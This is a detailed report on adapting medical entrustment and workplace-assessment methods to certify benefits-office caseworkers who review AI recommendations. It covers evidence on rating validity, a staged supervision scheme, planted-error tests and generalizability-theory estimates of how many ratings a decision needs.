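Suppose trainee A handles 95 of 100 cases correctly and never asks for help. Trainee B can handle only 90, but recognises eight of the other ten as too difficult and calls the supervisor, who deals with them correctly. Five of A's patients receive the wrong treatment, compared with two of B's. A would still score higher on a test that doesn't allow candidates to ask for help. B is safer at level 3, where a supervisor is available, but at level 4 this advantage depends on whether there is still someone to call.

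Supervisors can explore this in what ten Cate and Taylor call an entrustment-based discussion. After a case, the supervisor asks what the trainee would do, whether they have the background knowledge, which risks they see and how they would respond to an unusual patient. Ten Cate and Taylor also suggest asking, "What will you do when you don't know what to do?" A trainee can prepare a good answer to that, so the supervisor should also check whether the trainee has called for help when a case became difficult.

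Honesty and humility are harder to assess than technical skill, and a supervisor who has seen little of either may judge by general impression, taking a quiet trainee to be unsure or a confident one to be reliable. Specific events are better evidence, such as a trainee reporting their own prescribing error before anyone else found it, or going back to check a test result as promised.

### Whether the ratings predict later performance

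Research on EPAs has expanded quickly, but little of it tests whether entrustment decisions turn out to be right. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 478 studies. Only ten were randomised controlled trials, and only 61 mentioned any effort to validate the assessment tools. The studies scored an average of 52.6% on a quality checklist, although newer ones tended to score higher.

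Earlier ratings partly predict later ones. *Model-Based Operative Performance Expectations for Quantifying Competency in General Surgery* (Krumm, Marcotte and George, 2023) analysed 63,248 ratings of operations performed by 2,605 trainees in 70 US programmes. Trainees with more successful ratings for a procedure were more likely to be rated ready for practice on it later. The paper's model had an area under the curve of 0.81, which means that, given one performance rated practice-ready and one that was not, it would give the first a higher probability of being practice-ready 81% of the time.

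Earlier ratings alone don't explain that accuracy, because the model also used the trainee's year of training, which was the largest source of variation. Differences between raters accounted for more variation than differences between trainees. The outcome it predicted was also another supervisor's opinion, so the study shows that ratings are predictable but doesn't show that highly rated trainees operate more safely.

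Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers*, compared entrustment ratings with observed behaviour among 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for critically ill neurology patients. Each participant managed two simulated emergencies, and raters scored videos of them on a 43-item checklist. The scores correlated moderately with physicians' entrustment ratings (0.57) but not with those of senior nurse practitioners and physician assistants (−0.02), who had rated only 17 of the participants.

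Two problems weaken the result for physicians. The people who scored the videos had also given entrustment ratings, so their opinion of a colleague could have influenced both scores. The physicians' ratings also correlated more strongly with months of experience (0.85) than with performance in the simulation, so the physicians may have been judging experience as much as skill.

Most evidence about patients comes from the Milestones, a related system of competency scales. The US accreditation body for specialist training requires programmes to rate residents on these scales, which usually run from 1 to 5. Level 4 means the resident is ready for unsupervised practice. Milestones ratings describe a doctor's abilities but don't authorise the doctor to do a particular task, so they provide only indirect evidence about entrustment.

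Milestone ratings are only weakly related to examination results. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology*, describe a study by Sun and colleagues of 1,849 anaesthesiology residents. Average Milestone ratings at the end of training correlated at only 0.11 to 0.14 with scores in the specialty's certifying examination, so they explained less than 2% of the variation. The ratings could be inaccurate, or the examination could measure something different from daily work. The Malaysian pharmacy students' examination scores were just as weakly related to their results with mystery shoppers.

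The most encouraging study of patient outcomes is *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, by Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024). They linked the ratings that 327 vascular surgeons received six months before graduation to 4,213 aortic repairs the surgeons later performed. Major complications occurred in 9.5% of the operations. Among graduates of programmes with an average rating of 3.5, each additional point on a surgeon's own rating was associated with half the odds of a major complication (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.26 to 0.95). For programmes with averages of 3.75, 4 or 4.25, the relationship was not statistically significant.

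Smith and colleagues suggest that the programmes with lower averages may have used the scale more honestly. That is plausible, but the study wasn't designed to test it. A full point is also a large difference, about three times the standard deviation of surgeons' ratings around their programme's average. Half of the surgeons had performed eight or fewer of the operations, and the researchers could match only about 40% of graduates to patient records.

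In general surgery, a study by Kendrick and colleagues compared the ratings of 701 residents with the results of 12,400 operations in their first two years of practice and found no relationship. Patients had severe complications after 9% of operations and died after 5%, whether or not the surgeon had been rated proficient. Smith and colleagues had used only the 15 ratings that experts considered relevant to the aortic operation, which might explain the different result. But in Kendrick's study, ratings of technical performance didn't predict outcomes either when analyzed separately.

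Ratings of communication and professionalism have a more consistent record. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of 1,349 physicians with 87,885 patient surveys from their first year of practice. Physicians rated at least 3.5 for communication received the best possible overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for those rated lower. The difference is small, and the sample included fewer than 3% of the trainees with ratings, because most worked where the survey company had no data. An earlier study by Han and colleagues also linked low ratings for these qualities to patient complaints.

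Studies of graduates may underestimate how well ratings identify weak trainees. Programmes can hold back trainees with low ratings or give them extra help, which can prevent the complications the ratings predicted. Trainees who never practise alone don't appear in the results. This may help explain weak correlations, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. A better test would follow doctors formally entrusted with one task and compare their unsupervised results with the evidence the committee used to entrust them.

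## Building entrustment stages for AI overseers

Nobody appears to have published a tested scheme for giving AI overseers more independence in stages. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical schools don't even have agreed instruments for certifying that learners can use AI safely. A staged scheme for the benefits office is therefore only a proposal, and the office would have to adjust the scheme's numbers while using it.

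Ordinary benefits work does have staged schemes. Colorado HCPF's *Benchmarks & Expectations*, training slides for caseworkers, describes one in which reviewers check every case a new caseworker processes until 24 of the latest 30 have passed. The caseworker then usually moves to a new kind of task, and reviewers keep checking every case for another month. If at least 80% of those cases pass, the share they check falls to 50%. It then falls to 25% and finally to zero if the caseworker meets the same pass mark at each monthly review.

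The scheme is easy to run and sensibly keeps full review when the task changes, but 30 cases are weak evidence. Someone who gets only 70% of cases right has about a one-in-six chance of passing on any given set of 30, and a rolling count gives them many attempts. The pass mark also measures competence only if caseworkers make the decisions themselves. Someone who approves every output of an AI system that is right 98% of the time could be working unchecked within a few months.

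### Describing the caseworker's task

The eight parts of a medical entrustment description fit the caseworker's task fairly well.

| Part | Entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Title | Validating AI recommendations on applications for the low-income benefit |
| Specification and limitations | Includes checking income, rent and household size; accepting, changing or referring recommendations; recording reasons; stopping the system. Leaves out suspected fraud, hardship requests and other benefits. Applies to one software version and at least five minutes per file |
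| Risks in case of failure | A family loses a month's income; an overpaid family has to repay money it has spent; the same error affects hundreds of applicants; needless rejections delay payments |
| Competency domains | Benefit rules, knowledge of this AI system, careful checking, communication with colleagues |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | A passed knowledge test; 30 complete files decided without AI; willingness to ask for help and to stop the system |
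| Information sources | Known-error cases, observed reviews, case discussions, override logs, appeal results |
| Supervision level and stage | Level 3 after about three months; level 4 after about eight |
| Expiry | Three months without reviewing files |

The 30 files decided by hand are included because a caseworker who has only worked with recommendations may never learn to decide a claim. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, call this "never-skilling". *AI In Dental Education* proposes staged training for dental schools, in which students would take on AI-related tasks only after showing they can work without AI, and would still have their unaided reasoning tested later.

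### The five levels

| Level | What the caseworker does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes reviews and decides practice files | Makes every real decision |
| 2 | Reviews real files | Checks every decision before it takes effect |
| 3 | Reviews real files and calls for help when needed | Stays available and checks 20% of decisions within a week |
| 4 | Works alone | Monitors planted cases and a random 5% of decisions |
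| 5 | Supervises other overseers | Compares the caseworker's judgements with another supervisor's |

Level 2 is easier to arrange in an office than in a hospital, because an office can hold a letter until a senior colleague has checked the decision, while a surgeon's supervisor has to be in the room to prevent a mistake. The legal position also changes between levels 2 and 3. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, so the office should treat the senior colleague as the assigned overseer until the caseworker has shown competence.

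Checking every file takes a lot of senior staff time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes a US state where experienced staff needed less than five minutes to check only the income in a case, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 7.5 minutes each, the 40 files a caseworker reviews in a day would take a senior colleague five hours to check. A 20% sample would take one hour and a 5% sample 15 minutes. An office short of senior staff will therefore be tempted to promote people to level 3 early, which is a good reason to decide in advance what evidence promotion requires.

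### Evidence for each step up

| Step | Known-error cases | Observed reviews | Case discussion | Override logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 20 practice files; catches at least one error of each kind | Five practice files, with the caseworker thinking aloud | One, on the system's known weaknesses | None yet |
| 2 to 3 | 100-file test; rejects at least 16 of 20 wrong outputs and at most 8 of 80 correct ones | Ten real files, split between two assessors | Two satisfactory discussions | The latest 200 decisions, all checked, with no serious error left in place |
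| 3 to 4 | Catches at least 80 of 100 errors planted in ordinary work | Ten files, including some from busy days | Two on situations the caseworker hasn't met, plus a drill in stopping the system | A recheck of 100 overrides and 100 accepted outputs |
| 4 to 5 | Keeps to the level 4 standard and finds known mistakes in colleagues' reviews | Leads a case discussion while an assessor watches | Defends a recommendation about a colleague's level | Reaches the same conclusions as a second supervisor on the same files |

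The wide uncertainty around a score of 16 out of 20 is tolerable for level 3, where a senior colleague still checks a fifth of the decisions. Level 4 needs the more precise estimate from 100 planted errors, even though collecting them takes about four months. The pass marks are illustrative, and an office that can't accept missing one wrong refusal in five should set a higher one.

The two discussions come from a rule at the Utrecht medical school. Ten Cate and Taylor write that, for most smaller activities, students there need two recent satisfactory case discussions and two satisfactory brief observations before working under indirect supervision. They add that the evidence should cover a representative range of cases, and that removing supervision requires more evidence than reducing it.

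Evidence for level 4 has to come mainly from ordinary work because people may behave differently in a trial. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI tool that drafted questions for unemployment claimants and employers. Its results were much better than those in historical records, but no better than those of staff working without AI in the same test environment. Staff may have taken more care than usual because they knew researchers would examine their work.

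The recheck of logs must include accepted outputs as well as overrides. Checking overrides can reveal unnecessary rejections, but an error the caseworker missed looks the same in the log as a correct output they accepted.

A small panel should decide on each step, and the caseworker should be able to ask for promotion, as ten Cate and Taylor recommend for trainees. The panel might refuse someone who caught 80 planted errors if nearly all of them involved back pay. But it shouldn't promote anyone who scores below the minimum on known-error cases, however impressive their colleagues find them. Medical committees have more freedom to set scores aside, but a medical supervisor can often see a trainee struggling, whereas nobody can see a caseworker fail to notice an error.

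### Stepping down

An office should reduce a caseworker's independence when the evidence for it no longer holds. Some reasons concern the caseworker's performance:

- The caseworker accepts a wrong output that could seriously harm the applicant, although the file contained the evidence. They return to level 2 until an assessor has discussed the case with them.
- They fail to stop the system when a stated stopping condition occurs. They return to level 2 until they pass a new drill.
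- They catch 12 or fewer of 20 consecutive planted errors. The supervisor checks more of their work, and a second low result in a row moves them down a level.

Caseworkers can also return to closer supervision for reasons unrelated to their performance. A caseworker who hasn't reviewed files for three months returns to level 2 and takes a new test. After a significant change to the software, the benefit rules or the time per file, everyone affected returns to closer supervision until the office has tested the new arrangement. The office should record these cases separately so that they aren't mistaken for poor performance. If overrides suddenly rise or fall, the office should review the files but shouldn't move anyone down a level for that reason alone, because the system may have changed.

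The rule about planted errors requires two low results because one could easily be bad luck. A caseworker who still catches 80% of errors has about a 3% chance of a low result, meaning 12 or fewer caught, in any set of 20. Over 13 sets in a year, the chance of at least one low result is about one in three. A caseworker whose catch rate has fallen to 50% has an 87% chance of a low result on each set, so the rule would usually identify them within two months.

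### Changing one fact in a case

Scores show which errors a caseworker caught, but not whether the caseworker understood them. Someone who has heard that the system miscounts back pay may have learned only to subtract it. A case discussion can reveal this gap if the assessor changes a fact and asks what the caseworker would do.

Medical supervisors ask this kind of question in entrustment-based discussions. *Entrustment-based discussions* (Ten Cate, 2021) recommends 10 to 15 minutes for each, usually after the trainee has carried out the activity. A pocket card for Dutch supervisors, *Gebruiken van de ‘Entrustment Based Discussion’* (VRA & FMS, 2018), suggests setting an alarm and warns against spending too long on the diagnosis, since the risks and the changed facts matter more. The supervisor finishes by judging how much supervision the trainee needs and explaining why.

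Suppose the caseworker has correctly reversed the refusal of the applicant with €600 in back pay, whose regular €1,200 is under the €1,500 limit. The assessor could then make any of these changes:

| Changed fact | Sound answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The €600 is overtime and appears on every payslip | Count it as regular income and let the refusal stand | Whether the caseworker knows why back pay is different |
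| Regular pay is €1,550, and the €600 is still back pay | Correct the recorded income, but still refuse | Whether they can separate a wrong figure from a wrong decision |
| The payslip calls the €600 an "adjustment" | Ask for evidence of what it was | Whether they notice that something is missing |
| The applicant is 45 instead of 30 | Change nothing, since age doesn't affect this benefit | Whether they can ignore an irrelevant fact |
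| Two other applicants were wrongly refused for the same reason that day | Reverse the refusal, suspend the system and alert its manager | Whether they see a pattern |

*Adaptive Expertise in Continuing Pharmacy Professional Development* recommends the same technique. In its example, a learner has made the right decision about a prescription for hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The supervisor asks what would change if the patient were 45 years old or were leaving hospital after brain surgery. To answer, the learner has to apply the principles of safe opioid use for patients who aren't used to the drug, and can't just repeat that this dose was too high.

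The assessor should agree on the right answers with a second official beforehand. Gosciak and colleagues had two experts confirm each answer in a set of 770 questions about food benefits. The answers to 25 of the questions depended on the client's circumstances. For example, an older client receiving social security payments could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a client under 60 who wasn't legally disabled could not. An office could collect similar pairs of cases from its own rules.

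The assessor should also choose the case, and sometimes pick one where the caseworker accepted the AI's output. If caseworkers choose, they will probably bring errors they are proud to have caught.

Good answers in a discussion don't prove that the caseworker opens the payslip on a busy afternoon, so they can't make up for a low hit rate. A badly timed discussion can also do harm. Trainee doctors interviewed for *An Offer You Can't Refuse* tended to take a series of questions from a supervisor as a sign of distrust, and one said the conversation turned into "a kind of exam". A caseworker who is questioned like this after asking for help may stop asking. It makes sense to schedule assessed discussions separately and answer requests for help directly.

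### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

A supervising surgeon often learns quickly that an operation has gone wrong. Errors in benefit decisions can take longer to surface, since a wrongly refused applicant may appeal months later or never. US states therefore audit random samples of food benefit cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes how auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and gather new information. This finds errors that a second look at the file would miss, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. But the sample comes from households that receive benefits, so an office copying this method would also need to sample refusals. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food benefit denials are incorrect.

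The benefits office can use cases with known errors to give the caseworker quick feedback, and add audit and appeal results to the caseworker's record when they arrive. It should judge the caseworker only on what the file could have revealed at the time, and count undisclosed wages as a problem with the process. Under any staging scheme, some errors will remain unknown because they leave no trace and nobody investigates them.

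Medical entrustment also assumes that the supervisor is better at the task than the trainee. With AI, the trainee may know the system better. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* notes that many learners will have more experience with AI than their teachers. Senior officials also don't necessarily agree on the benefit rules. Magesh and colleagues describe a "benefits roulette" in which the result may depend more on who decides the claim than on its facts.

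Nobody should therefore become a supervisor on seniority alone. Senior colleagues should take the same known-error test as everyone else, and caseworkers should be able to contest a supervisor's correction. DFR, a US benefits agency, has a rebuttal process in which team leads re-evaluate disputed case reviews. The first supervisors are harder to assess because the office has no level 5 staff to do it. The office could use published appeal rulings and outside legal experts to establish the correct answers. This works for income calculations, but the problem remains unsolved for hardship requests, where experts disagree.

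The ability to catch rare errors is hard to assess in medicine too. If one file in 1,000 contains a serious error, a caseworker who reviews 40 files a day will meet about nine in a year. Even if they catch all nine, their true miss rate could be as high as 28%. Planted cases and stopping drills can supply more examples, and assessors can change the facts of a case in discussion to cover situations that have never occurred. Ten Cate accepts that supervisors sometimes entrust trainees with tasks nobody has seen them do, since trust always rests on limited observation.

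An office can limit what it has to take on trust by requiring a second person to check certain decisions at every level, such as ending a family's existing benefit. An assessor still can't plant or ask about errors that nobody has thought of, and good results on familiar errors are only indirect evidence that a caseworker would notice a new one.

A software update can change the caseworker's task overnight, whereas a surgeon's patients have much the same anatomy from one week to the next. The office should run the new version on its known-error files before release, tell caseworkers what has changed, and return everyone to closer checking until they pass a short test. To detect changes that come without warning, the office could run the same 50 closed files through the system every week and investigate any change in the recommendations. This would reveal many silent updates, but it would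 miss a failure that affects only types of application not included in those files.

The last difference is the number of decisions, which affects how much harm the same level of skill allows. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong and the caseworker catches 80% of the errors. At 40 files a day, the caseworker misses about 35 errors in a year of 220 working days. At 300 a day, they miss about 264, and probably more, because a seven-and-a-half-hour day leaves 90 seconds per file. The experienced staff in the US example needed several times as long.

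A caseworker with 90 seconds per file can't complete a five-minute check, whatever their entrustment level. The description should set a maximum workload, and an office that can't stay within it should define a different task. For example, the caseworker might examine only files flagged by a risk model or a second AI system, plus a random sample of the rest. In the US simulation, combining AI flags with risk scores cost about one-seventh as much as using risk scores alone, but the simulation's rates of flagging and correcting errors are assumptions. It is also unclear how well people stay attentive in such a job. A caseworker certified for full reviews would need a new assessment before starting it.

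### Entrusting the AI system

Entrustment can also apply to the tool. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues, including ten Cate, 2025) proposes deciding how far to trust AI with particular tasks in medical education, such as screening medical school applications. The criteria are the tool's ability to do the task accurately, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). The paper also proposes an entrustment scale specifically for AI.

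Patil and colleagues turn this idea into six levels, ordered by how much harm an unreviewed error could do. Level 0 covers tasks that AI shouldn't do, such as deciding on admissions without review. Level 5 allows AI to inform important decisions about students if the school tests it locally, keeps an audit trail, holds a person accountable and allows appeals. Unlike on a scale for trainees, a higher level therefore doesn't mean less supervision. They also stress that an AI tool doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction or bear responsibility, and may get worse after an update. *SCALES-AI*, another scale for AI tools, requires a new evaluation whenever the model, its prompts or the relevant guidelines change.

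The benefits office has to make both kinds of decision. What it entrusts to the AI system determines the caseworker's task. If the system may only recommend, the caseworker reviews every application. If the office lets it approve routine renewals, the caseworker has to look for patterns across many approvals, and earlier results on single files are weak evidence that they can do this. What the office can safely entrust to the system also depends on the caseworker, since a system that is safe with level 4 caseworkers may be unsafe with people who approve everything. *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education* quotes Gin and colleagues' view that trust in a tool depends partly on the context and on the accountability of the person using it.

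The office must keep the evidence for the two decisions separate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and caseworkers correct 12 of them. Judging by the override log, the office would conclude that the system was right 98.8% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. If the caseworkers became complacent and corrected only four, the system would appear to have improved to 99.6%, and the office might reduce review further. The office should therefore judge the system on a random sample of files that officials have decided without seeing its recommendations, and judge the caseworkers on cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong.

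A more accurate system doesn't justify a lower standard for caseworkers either. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the office would have to rely more on planted cases to keep caseworkers alert and to check whether they still qualify for their level.

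## How many workplace ratings a decision needs

In the staged scheme, two assessors watch a caseworker review ten real files before the caseworker moves to level 3. This is a form of workplace-based assessment, which means rating a person's performance on real tasks during ordinary work. Ten files may be enough or far too few, depending on how much the ratings reflect the caseworker and how much they reflect which assessors watched and which files came up.

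### What goes into one rating

Suppose ratings in the office average 3 on the five-level supervision scale, and one caseworker deserves a 3.6. The assessor is strict and rates everyone half a level lower than other assessors would. The file is easy, which raises the rating by 0.2, but the caseworker is distracted that morning, which lowers it by 0.3. The caseworker therefore gets a 3.0, the office average.

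Nobody can separate the influences on a single rating, but with enough ratings, researchers can estimate how much each influence usually matters. They use generalizability theory. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on the theory for psychologists who record brain and heart activity. The theory starts from a person's universe score, the average they would get if every suitable assessor rated them on every relevant task in every relevant setting.

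The analysis starts with a generalizability study, in which researchers split the variance of existing ratings (a measure of how widely they differ) into parts due to the person, the assessor, the task and so on. They then use those parts in a decision study to predict how reliable a person's average would be with more ratings, or with the same number from more assessors.

For decisions against a fixed standard, they calculate the Phi coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

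Phi = P / (P + error)

error = (A + PA)/a + (T + PT)/t + AT/(a × t) + S/s + E/n

The capital letters stand for variances:

- P: differences between people's universe scores
- A: differences in strictness between assessors
- PA: an assessor's particular view of one person
- T: differences in difficulty between tasks
- PT: a person's particular strengths and weaknesses across tasks
- AT: an assessor's strictness on particular tasks
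- S: differences between settings, such as quiet and busy days
- E: whatever is peculiar to a single encounter, including chance

The small letters are the numbers of assessors (a), tasks (t), settings (s) and ratings (n). If the same assessor watches the person work on one more file of a familiar kind, only n rises, so only E/n shrinks. If a new assessor watches, a also rises, and the errors due to assessors shrink too. Nothing divides P, because collecting more ratings doesn't change how much people really differ.

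A related index, the generalizability coefficient, leaves A, T, AT and S out of the error. It suits rankings, since an assessor who rates every caseworker half a level too low doesn't change their order. An office that issues certificates needs Phi, because that assessor could fail caseworkers who should pass.

### Ratings of surgeons in Taiwan

In *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a whole country's training in ear, nose and throat surgery. Between August 2022 and May 2026, 448 assessors recorded 45,526 observations of 466 residents in 35 programmes, rating each observation on a five-level supervision scale. The observations covered 11 tasks, such as managing patients with vertigo, in five settings, including the operating room and the emergency department.

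Differences between residents accounted for only 26.9% of the variance, so a single observation has a Phi of about 0.27. The largest part, 40.1%, was specific to the individual encounter and could reflect the patient, the resident's form that day or an inconsistent assessor. The researchers couldn't separate these because no two assessors rated the same encounter. Difficult cases received ratings about a third of a level lower, but adjusting for difficulty only reduced the encounter's share to 39.1%.

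Spreading the observations across assessors, tasks and settings made the average much more dependable. Chen and colleagues project a Phi of 0.65 for ten observations by three assessors, covering three tasks and two settings. Phi rises to 0.76 with 20 observations over five assessors, five tasks and three settings, and to 0.80 with 30 over six assessors, six tasks and four settings. The gains after that are small, and even 100 observations give only 0.88.

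The same variance components show what happens if one assessor gives all 20 ratings. The last two columns of the table show each component's contribution after dividing by the number of assessors, tasks, settings or ratings.

| Source of variance | Share of a single rating (%) | 20 ratings, five assessors | 20 ratings, one assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident (P) | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Assessor's strictness (A) | 10.8 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
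| Assessor's view of this resident (PA) | 10.4 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Task (T) | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Resident's strengths by task (PT) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Assessor's strictness by task (AT) | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Setting (S) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Single encounter (E) | 40.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total error | 73.1 | 8.4 | 25.9 |
| **Phi** | **0.27** | **0.76** | **0.51** |

With one assessor, the error triples and Phi falls from 0.76 to 0.51, even though the number of ratings, tasks and settings stays the same. Even if this assessor watched the resident an unlimited number of times, on every task and in every setting, Phi would not rise above 0.56, because every rating would still reflect the assessor's strictness and opinion of the resident. By contrast, ten ratings from ten assessors would be about as dependable as 20 from five.

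The difference matters most near the pass mark. Suppose the panel requires an average of 3.5, and a candidate's universe score is 3.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the candidate would pass by luck about 17% of the time with 20 ratings from five assessors, and about 29% of the time with 20 ratings from a single assessor.

Ratings in real training records were less evenly spread across assessors and settings than the projections assume. Of the 466 residents, 88% had at least 30 observations, but only 71% also had the six assessors, six tasks and four settings. For a typical resident, one assessor supplied 27% of the ratings and one setting supplied half of them. A training office that only counted completed forms would therefore have wrongly judged many records sufficient.

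These figures describe a resident's average over the whole specialty. Chen and colleagues warn that the figures don't measure how dependable a decision about one task would be, and a certificate for one task needs that measure. Chen and colleagues also treat 0.70 and 0.80 as conventional reference points, and no study has shown that decisions become safe at either value.

### Why other studies recommend other numbers

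In *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment*, Tessmann, Marty and colleagues found a lower number for trainee anaesthetists in Switzerland. Over five months in 2021, 306 supervisors used a phone app to record 3,936 assessments of 295 trainees. The researchers concluded that 12 assessments were enough for a coefficient above 0.7, if four supervisors each rated three different tasks.

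The reliability analysis used only 20 trainees, chosen because their records contained the right combination of tasks and supervisors. The ratings had no consequences, and supervisors might rate differently if a low score could delay a trainee's career. Nearly half of all assessments came from supervisor-trainee pairs with at least four assessments each. The typical trainee collected only eight assessments in the five months, from three supervisors. The paper also gives 12 as the total number of assessments needed for a reliability of 0.8, with six tasks and four supervisors, but six times four is 24.

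Park and colleagues studied 2,701 evaluations of 142 internal medicine residents at one US institution. According to *Programmatic assessment and competency development in postgraduate medical education* (Özturan, Daylan and colleagues, 2026), Park's team recommended at least 15 ratings per resident to exceed 0.70 and at least 25 to exceed 0.80. Supervisors gave these ratings at the end of a rotation, so each one covered a longer period of work than the single encounters that the Taiwanese and Swiss assessors rated.

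The Swiss and Taiwanese results are closer than they look. With 12 ratings from four assessors across three tasks, the Taiwanese variance components also give a Phi of about 0.7. The Taiwanese figure of 20 is higher mainly because the researchers calculated scenarios for 10 and 20 observations but none in between.

Other estimates for a reliability of 0.70 fall in the same range. Zhou and colleagues report that 10 observations were enough with a form developed at the University of Toronto. *The reliability of a portfolio* (2022) estimated that trainee anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand needed 12 assessments, or 20 for a reliability of 0.8. Giving more weight to the more informative kinds of assessment reduced these numbers to 9 and 15. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 1.7 times as many ratings, which fits both this study and Park's.

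The choice of coefficient can also change how many ratings appear to be enough. For ten observations in Taiwan, the generalizability coefficient was 0.77 and Phi was 0.65. A programme with a threshold of 0.7 could therefore justify stopping at ten by quoting the generalizability coefficient, which does not account for how strict its assessors are.

Another reason is how much the people in the study differ in ability. The Taiwanese residents ranged from beginners to doctors about to finish a four-and-a-half-year training programme. If the variance between them had been half as large, the same 20 ratings would have given a Phi of 0.61 instead of 0.76. As with the airport screeners, smaller differences are harder to measure reliably. Caseworkers who are all applying for level 4 probably differ less than the residents did.

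The number of ratings needed also depends on how much the assessors differ in strictness. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*, had five trained assessors rate 30 respiratory nurses in China over 12 weeks. Differences in strictness made up 0.14% of the variance, compared with 10.8% in Taiwan. They calculated that one assessor giving 11 ratings a week would be enough to reach 0.70, whereas in Taiwan one assessor could never reach it. An office shouldn't rely on one assessor unless it has checked that its assessors are interchangeable.

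Some forms never become reliable enough. Homer found that the forms used for trainee obstetricians and gynaecologists varied widely in reliability. *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions* (2024), a study at several institutions, concluded that the instruments it examined were not consistently reliable enough for high-stakes entrustment decisions.

### Whether better scales and training make assessors agree

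If assessors agreed more, an office would need fewer of them. Assessors may agree more when they use supervision scales than when they give ordinary grades. Tessmann and colleagues cite *Can I leave the theatre* (Weller, Misur and colleagues, 2014) as evidence that supervision scales roughly halve the number of assessments required on a common form for observing trainees with patients.

*Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability* (Eltayar, Aref and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of rating trainee orthopaedic surgeons in Egypt. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.27 when assessors relied on personal judgement and 0.54 when they used written descriptions of good and poor performance. It was between 0.68 and 0.81 when they used a scale of how much help the trainee had needed, from "I had to do" to "I did not need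 to be there".

The comparison is weak evidence for the scale itself. Assessors made the personal judgements before a training session and the other ratings after it, so the training could explain part of the improvement. They also used the scales for different kinds of assessment. Two assessors judged each case discussion, but a single assessor gave each rating on the supervision scale, and the researchers compared ratings from two occasions. Those pairs of ratings correlated at 0.95 or more, which is hard to reconcile with an alpha as low as 0.68.

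The evidence for training is no stronger. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, searched seven databases and found only 14 prospective studies of whether training improves doctors' ratings of trainees. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* reports a randomised trial in which 47 surgeons received either no training or frame-of-reference training, which teaches assessors to apply a shared standard. The surgeons then rated trainees stitching and tying knots, and the training had no significant effect. The Chinese assessors who agreed so well had been trained, but each also had more than ten years of experience, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

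Testing assessors may be more useful than assuming that their training worked. Smith, McColgan-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond reliability*, gave 22 Scottish pharmacists a 30-minute introduction to a rating form for behaviour such as teamwork and decision-making. The pharmacists then rated three scripted videos showing a good, a mediocre and a poor performance. The agreement coefficient was 0.60 among the nine experienced teachers and 0.38 among the 13 recently qualified pharmacists.

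The researchers also checked whether each assessor completed the form, agreed with an expert, ranked the three performances correctly, avoided being extremely strict or lenient, and noticed good behaviour within a poor performance. Only five of the nine experienced teachers and two of the 13 newer pharmacists met all five criteria. Someone who saw only the average of 0.60 would not have known that four of the experienced teachers fell short.

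A benefits office could make the same check by asking every assessor to rate screen recordings of the same three reviews, including one in which the caseworker approves a wrong refusal without opening the payslip. An assessor who rates that review highly shouldn't be assessing others yet.

### Applying the numbers to the caseworker

Nobody has published variance components for people who oversee AI, so the Taiwanese figures are only a starting point. The tasks would become kinds of application, such as those from employees, self-employed people and shared households. The settings could be quiet days, busy days and working from home.

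With those figures, Phi would be about 0.59 for ten observed reviews split between two assessors and covering three kinds of application and two settings. That is too low to base any decision on the ratings alone, but it is acceptable for the move to level 3, where the known-error test and later checks add protection.

At level 4 the caseworker works alone, so the staged scheme should require more than ten observed files. Twenty recent files, with five assessors observing four each, would bring Phi to about 0.76. The ten earlier ratings reflect how the caseworker worked months ago, although reusing them would save time. Each assessor should also observe on more than one day, so that a single bad afternoon can't affect all four of their ratings.

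A small office may have only three people who can assess. Twenty ratings from three assessors would give a Phi of 0.70, and doubling the ratings to 40 would raise it only to 0.72. Borrowing two assessors from a neighbouring office would raise Phi more, without any extra ratings. The office should also assign the assessors itself, since caseworkers who choose their own may pick lenient ones.

Finding assessors is harder than finding the staff time. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate, from outside anaesthesia, that an assessment form takes an average of three minutes to complete. Adding five minutes to watch the review and seven to discuss it makes 15 minutes per file. The table shows the estimated staff time for one decision about level 4.

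| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reviews | 20 files, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Case discussions | Two, 15 minutes each | 0.5 |
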